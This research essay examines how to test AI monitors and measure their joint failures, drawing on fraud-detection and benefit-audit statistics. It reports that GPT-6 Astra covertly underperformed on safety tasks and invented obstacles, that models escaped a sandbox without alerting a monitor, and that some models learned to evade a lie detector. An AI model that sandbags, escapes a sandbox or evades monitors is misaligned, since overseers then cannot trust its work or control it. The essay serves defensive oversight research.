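If limited capability is the main reason to consider a model safe, tests have to show what the model can really do. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

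OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Deliberately poor work is hard to flag because an honest model also abandons promising approaches and overestimates obstacles. The paired tasks exposed the behaviour because they showed what the same model achieved when the task appeared to have a different purpose.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the model wanted to sabotage safety work. It is stronger evidence that a model can perform below its ability without the monitors noticing, which might also explain a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. But the measured gap was modest, and a model that scores 10% when it could score 16% hasn't hidden a large capability.

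### Monitoring is getting harder

Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI aims not to apply strong training pressure directly to it, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to leave out reasoning that looks harmful. OpenAI has also promised to publish tests of how well monitors can use this reasoning, as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure during training, which could weaken every monitor that relies on that reasoning.

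An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that the most advanced models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored. Monitors that read the models' reasoning outperformed those given only their actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But Taylor and colleagues at AISI found that some of the properties that made monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

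*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

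In another test, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

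These models were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not whether they would do it without being told to. But the results concern the same abilities that Anthropic judged its July models unlikely to have: reasoning without a written trace, leaving things out of a written trace and acting without detection. Mythos 5.2 is newer than the models in the August report. A developer that reused the August argument for Mythos 5.2 would need new evidence on covert abilities, because the old evidence came from weaker models and most of the argument's other claims depend on that evidence.

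AISI still considers monitoring useful. The 45% figure comes from a monitor that was shown only the agent's actions, in the weakest sandbox. A developer can show its monitors the agent's reasoning as well and restrict the agent more tightly.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can start with limited deployment. Anthropic first used Model 2 internally in a limited way, in places with better controls. A model's behaviour in real use is a valuable signal because the model can't pass by correctly recognising that it is being tested. Real use can also correct for a weakness in the review before internal use, which Zvi points out relied mostly or entirely on tests of versions of the model saved before training had finished.

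A pilot of about 3,000 independent tasks with no incidents is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks, provided that monitors would notice every one. This may justify a wider release of an agent that sorts email, where one incident does limited damage. It does much less to justify release when a single incident could be catastrophic. A misaligned model might also behave well throughout the pilot because it has too little access to gain anything by misbehaving, and that would change when the developer gave it more.

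## How can shared failures be measured when real misbehaviour is rare?

A pilot without incidents provides little evidence about shared failures, because it may contain no harmful actions for the monitors to miss. To measure how often two monitors fail together, an overseer has to run both on the same actions, know which actions are harmful, and count the harmful ones that both miss.

### How many harmful cases it takes

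Suppose two monitors read *n* independent harmful cases and never both miss the same one. If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a joint miss, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

The table shows how many cases an overseer needs for stronger claims. The last column assumes that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that someone recognises every harmful one.

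| Claimed limit on joint misses | Cases needed, no joint miss | Cases needed, one joint miss | Everyday actions needed, no joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 million |

Multiplying monitors' separate miss rates to estimate how often they all miss the same case assumes that they fail independently. Suppose three monitors each miss 15 of 300 harmful cases, or 5%. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 8,000. But even if no case got past all three, the same 300 cases can't rule out a joint rate of 1 in 100, which is 80 times higher.

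The 300 cases can't test that assumption well either. If two of these monitors were independent, both would miss in 0.25% of cases, and a correlation of only 0.05 would nearly double that rate. The chance of seeing no joint miss in 300 cases is 47% if the monitors are independent and 23% if they have that correlation, so seeing none is only weak evidence of independence.

Running the second monitor only on cases that the first one misses saves computing, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmful cases needed for the test. If the first monitor misses 5% of harmful cases, the overseer needs about 1,500 of those misses, all caught by the second, to support the claim that both monitors miss at most 1 in 10,000 harmful cases. Finding 1,500 misses takes about 30,000 harmful cases.

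The cases also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of one attack mostly test that one attack. Zanolini tested notes written to persuade Claude Opus 5.5 to block correct payments, and they fooled it in none of 640 verdicts. If those verdicts were independent, the success rate of such notes would be below about 0.5%. But Zanolini points out that a zero result limits the estimated success rate only for the attacks tested.

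### What ordinary records leave out

A company's past decisions can supply cases, but they also determine which outcomes anyone learns about. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. The records showed whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

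Suppose an AI system would approve 700 loan applicants. Loan officers approved 600 of them, of whom 30 defaulted, and rejected the other 100, so we don't know how many of those 100 would have defaulted. The system's default rate could be anywhere from 4% (30 in 700) to 19% (130 in 700). More records from the same officers wouldn't narrow this range, but D'Amour explains that records from a randomised trial of two approval processes can.

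LinkedIn had the same problem with blocked logins. Freeman and colleagues had no labels for attempts that the existing defences had blocked, apart from one botnet attack, and warned that their data might not represent real account takeovers. They had reason to believe that takeovers were a small share of the blocked traffic, so they couldn't label every blocked login as an attack without counting false alarms as correct detections.

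Unflagged cases matter even more for measuring shared failures, because they include every case that all the signals missed. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how card payments are labelled. Investigators phone the cardholders behind a small number of the most suspicious payments. Other frauds come to light only if the customer disputes them. After a set time, the system labels every undisputed payment as genuine and trains on that label.

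Suppose a card system flags 800 of 1,000 frauds and customers report half of the rest. The records then contain 900 frauds, so the detection rate appears to be 89% instead of 80%. The 100 frauds that nobody noticed appear as legitimate payments that the system correctly allowed. When an AI agent plants a subtle flaw in a program, there may be no customer to dispute it. If monitors miss 200 of 1,000 such flaws and nobody reports any of them, the recorded detection rate is 100%.

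The bias can also feed back into the signals. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. If the model wrongly gives one kind of fraud a low score, nobody investigates those claims, so the model gets no data that would correct the mistake. The paper's simulations suggest that the model may not learn the right weights however many claims it processes.

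Blocking suspected cases can also distort later tests. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a fraud model at the payments company Stripe that performed much worse than the original when it was retrained a year later with the same method. The original had been blocking the frauds it recognised, so the frauds in the new training and test data were mainly ones it had missed.

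Labels also arrive late. In Manapat's example, Stripe leaves out the latest 60 days of payments to give customers time to dispute them. Corporate fraud can take far longer to emerge. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) reports delays of up to 16 years between a violation and its announcement by regulators, and treats a "not fraud" label as reliable only after eight years. Some labels never arrive. In one incident in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), only about 10% of the labels were available.

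### Checking cases at random

The direct way to measure shared failures is to review a random sample of cases, whether or not any signal flagged them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this for welfare benefits. For the financial year ending in 2025, it randomly selected about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of the total, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. Using the following year's reviews, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that fraud and error caused £9.9 billion in overpayments, or 3.2% of spending.

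A random sample is also a baseline for judging a targeted signal. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) reports that one of the Department for Work and Pensions' machine-learning models was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control sample (NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*). Without the control sample, the department would know how many problems it found among flagged claims but not whether the model had done better than random selection.

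This works for benefit claims because errors are common. A sample of 12,900 claims would contain only about one example of an error that occurs in 1 claim in 10,000. Missed harm by an AI agent may be rarer still. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitors catch 90% of harmful actions, about 1 unflagged action in 100,000 is harmful. At $20 per review, finding one missed harmful action would cost about $2 million, even if reviewers recognised every harmful action they saw.

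The overseer can reduce the cost by sampling some actions more heavily than others. Suppose half of the missed harm is among the 1% of unflagged actions with the highest suspicion scores. Reviewing that group finds one harmful action per 2,000 reviews, at a cost of about $40,000. But the other half has low scores and probably includes the cases where all the signals fail together, so the overseer still has to review some low-scoring actions and weight each one to represent the similar actions that nobody checked.

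Stripe used such weights to learn about payments that it would normally block. It let a random 5% of them through and waited to see which were fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, 5,000 of 100,000 high-scoring payments go through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the model must have identified about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds have low scores, so the model detects 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

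A better version lets through more of the payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Either way, the company knowingly accepts some fraud, and Manapat suggests setting a budget for it, such as $10,000 a month. An overseer of AI agents can't let a possibly catastrophic action through to see what happens. But a person can often judge a blocked email or command just by reading it.

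Random checks also take time from other work. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say card-fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because every such check leaves a more suspicious payment unexamined. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) measured this trade-off by simulating random checks on past transactions. A payment could go through automatically only if the checks had shown that similar payments were safe enough. On one set of online payments, with labels arriving after three days, people had to review the following shares of all payments.

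| Share checked at random | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Too few checks left people reviewing payments the system could have handled, and too many checks became the main source of work. The best rate differed in Deng's other data sets, so 10% isn't a general rule.

To measure joint misses, the overseer also has to run every signal on the sampled cases. In a cascade, the expensive monitor runs only on cases that the cheap one escalates, so ordinary records don't show whether the expensive monitor would have caught the cases that the cheap one passed.

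### Building the cases instead

Because real cases are scarce, most tests of AI monitors use cases that someone has found by hand or constructed. To estimate how often its monitor missed real cheating on evaluations, AISI tested it on examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because cheating that people overlook can't enter the test set, and the monitor may miss the same kind.

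Researchers can construct as many cases of misbehaviour as they need. For example, they can instruct a model to sabotage a program while completing an ordinary task, and repeat this across thousands of programs. But cases from one process may share a style. The model might always explain its sabotage in a comment, or make the harmful change in a separate final step. A text monitor, a probe and a human reviewer could then all pick up the same clue.

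Suppose two monitors catch every case that contains such a clue, and both miss the same 30% of cases without it. If 90% of the test cases contain the clue, the measured joint miss rate is 3%. If real misbehaviour never contains it, the true rate is 30%. Adding thousands of test cases from the same process would make the 3% estimate more precise without moving it closer to 30%.

AISI's *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the test cases.

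Some kinds of failure are also difficult to construct. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests whether language models notice when an AI-written medical note leaves something out. Creating such a note requires removing every trace of a fact, and 44% of the researchers' attempts failed verification. An existing benchmark avoids this difficulty by including only notes with incorrect content, so it provides no evidence about omissions, which the study describes as the dominant kind of error in practice. Several judges could all do well on that benchmark and still miss the same omissions.

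An overseer can produce harmless cases by the same process as the harmful ones. If the monitors flag the harmless cases too, they are probably reacting to the cases' style. The overseer can also have separate teams build cases by different methods, then report the joint miss rate for each method. An average over all the methods could hide one whose cases every monitor misses. Neither precaution covers a kind of misbehaviour that no team thought of.

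### Correlations that change

A measured correlation between monitors' errors may not hold once the monitors or their inputs change. If a developer rebuilds two monitors on the same new model, their errors may suddenly become much more alike. A change in the inputs can have the same effect, as when the first COVID-19 lockdowns made several fraud indicators fail at once.

An overseer can watch the inputs for changes while waiting for labels, but some changes don't show up in the inputs. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial changes to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. Indicators that needed no labels detected every change in what the transactions looked like, but none of the changes in which transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers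 produce this second kind of change, and so would an AI agent that learned to make harmful code look routine.

Deng proves that past labels can't guarantee a limit on today's error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change. One solution is to set aside part of the acceptable error rate for a possible rise since the data was collected. If the rate hasn't changed, supporting a 1% limit takes 299 cases without an error. If it might have risen by half a percentage point, the old cases must support a limit of 0.5%, which takes 598. If it might have risen by a full point, no number of old cases is enough.

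In simulations where the error rate had risen above the acceptable limit, Deng's method wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of trials if it made no allowance for change. It did so in up to 61% with half the correct allowance, and in about 4% with the correct allowance. Too large an allowance was safe but usually prevented automation even where it was justified. Nobody knows the right allowance for AI monitors, so an overseer should at least repeat the joint test whenever the agent, a monitor or the agent's type of work changes.

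### Signals that lose value through training

Training a model to satisfy a signal makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a model's harmful behaviours, including 4.5% that both miss. The developer uses the first monitor in training and eliminates everything it flags. The first monitor misses all the harmful behaviour that remains, so its detection rate falls from 90% to zero. The second monitor misses 45% of what remains, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 55%, although the developer never trained against it.

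This example assumes that training only removes behaviours, but training can also teach the model new ways to satisfy the signal. An early case involved reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer and serve as targets in training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models so that the model in training couldn't exploit the quirks of just one. This reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors. Combinations worked better when the reward models had separate initial training than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

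In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the same danger with a lie detector. They used it to help label the answers a model learned from, which came from a dataset of 65,000 examples with paired truthful and deceptive replies. Under one training method, in which the model tries out its own answers, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. An overseer who then relied on that detector would have been badly misled.

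However, the same method produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if the researchers kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. A second method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training on a signal can therefore improve a model's behaviour while making the signal less useful for checking it.

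Keeping a probe out of training makes a low reading from it better evidence that the training worked, because the model has had no opportunity to learn to satisfy the probe. But the developer gives up whatever improvement the probe could have produced. That loss may be large, because the most accurate detector is the most useful one both for training and for checking the result.

A developer can build one detector for training and another for checking, but the second is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. The developer also has to keep the second out of less obvious forms of training. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe reading, that reading is weaker evidence than if the version had been chosen without the probe. The same happens, as with alignment benchmarks, if the developer adjusts the training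 until the reading falls. To confirm that a repair worked, the developer therefore needs another signal that played no part in the repair.
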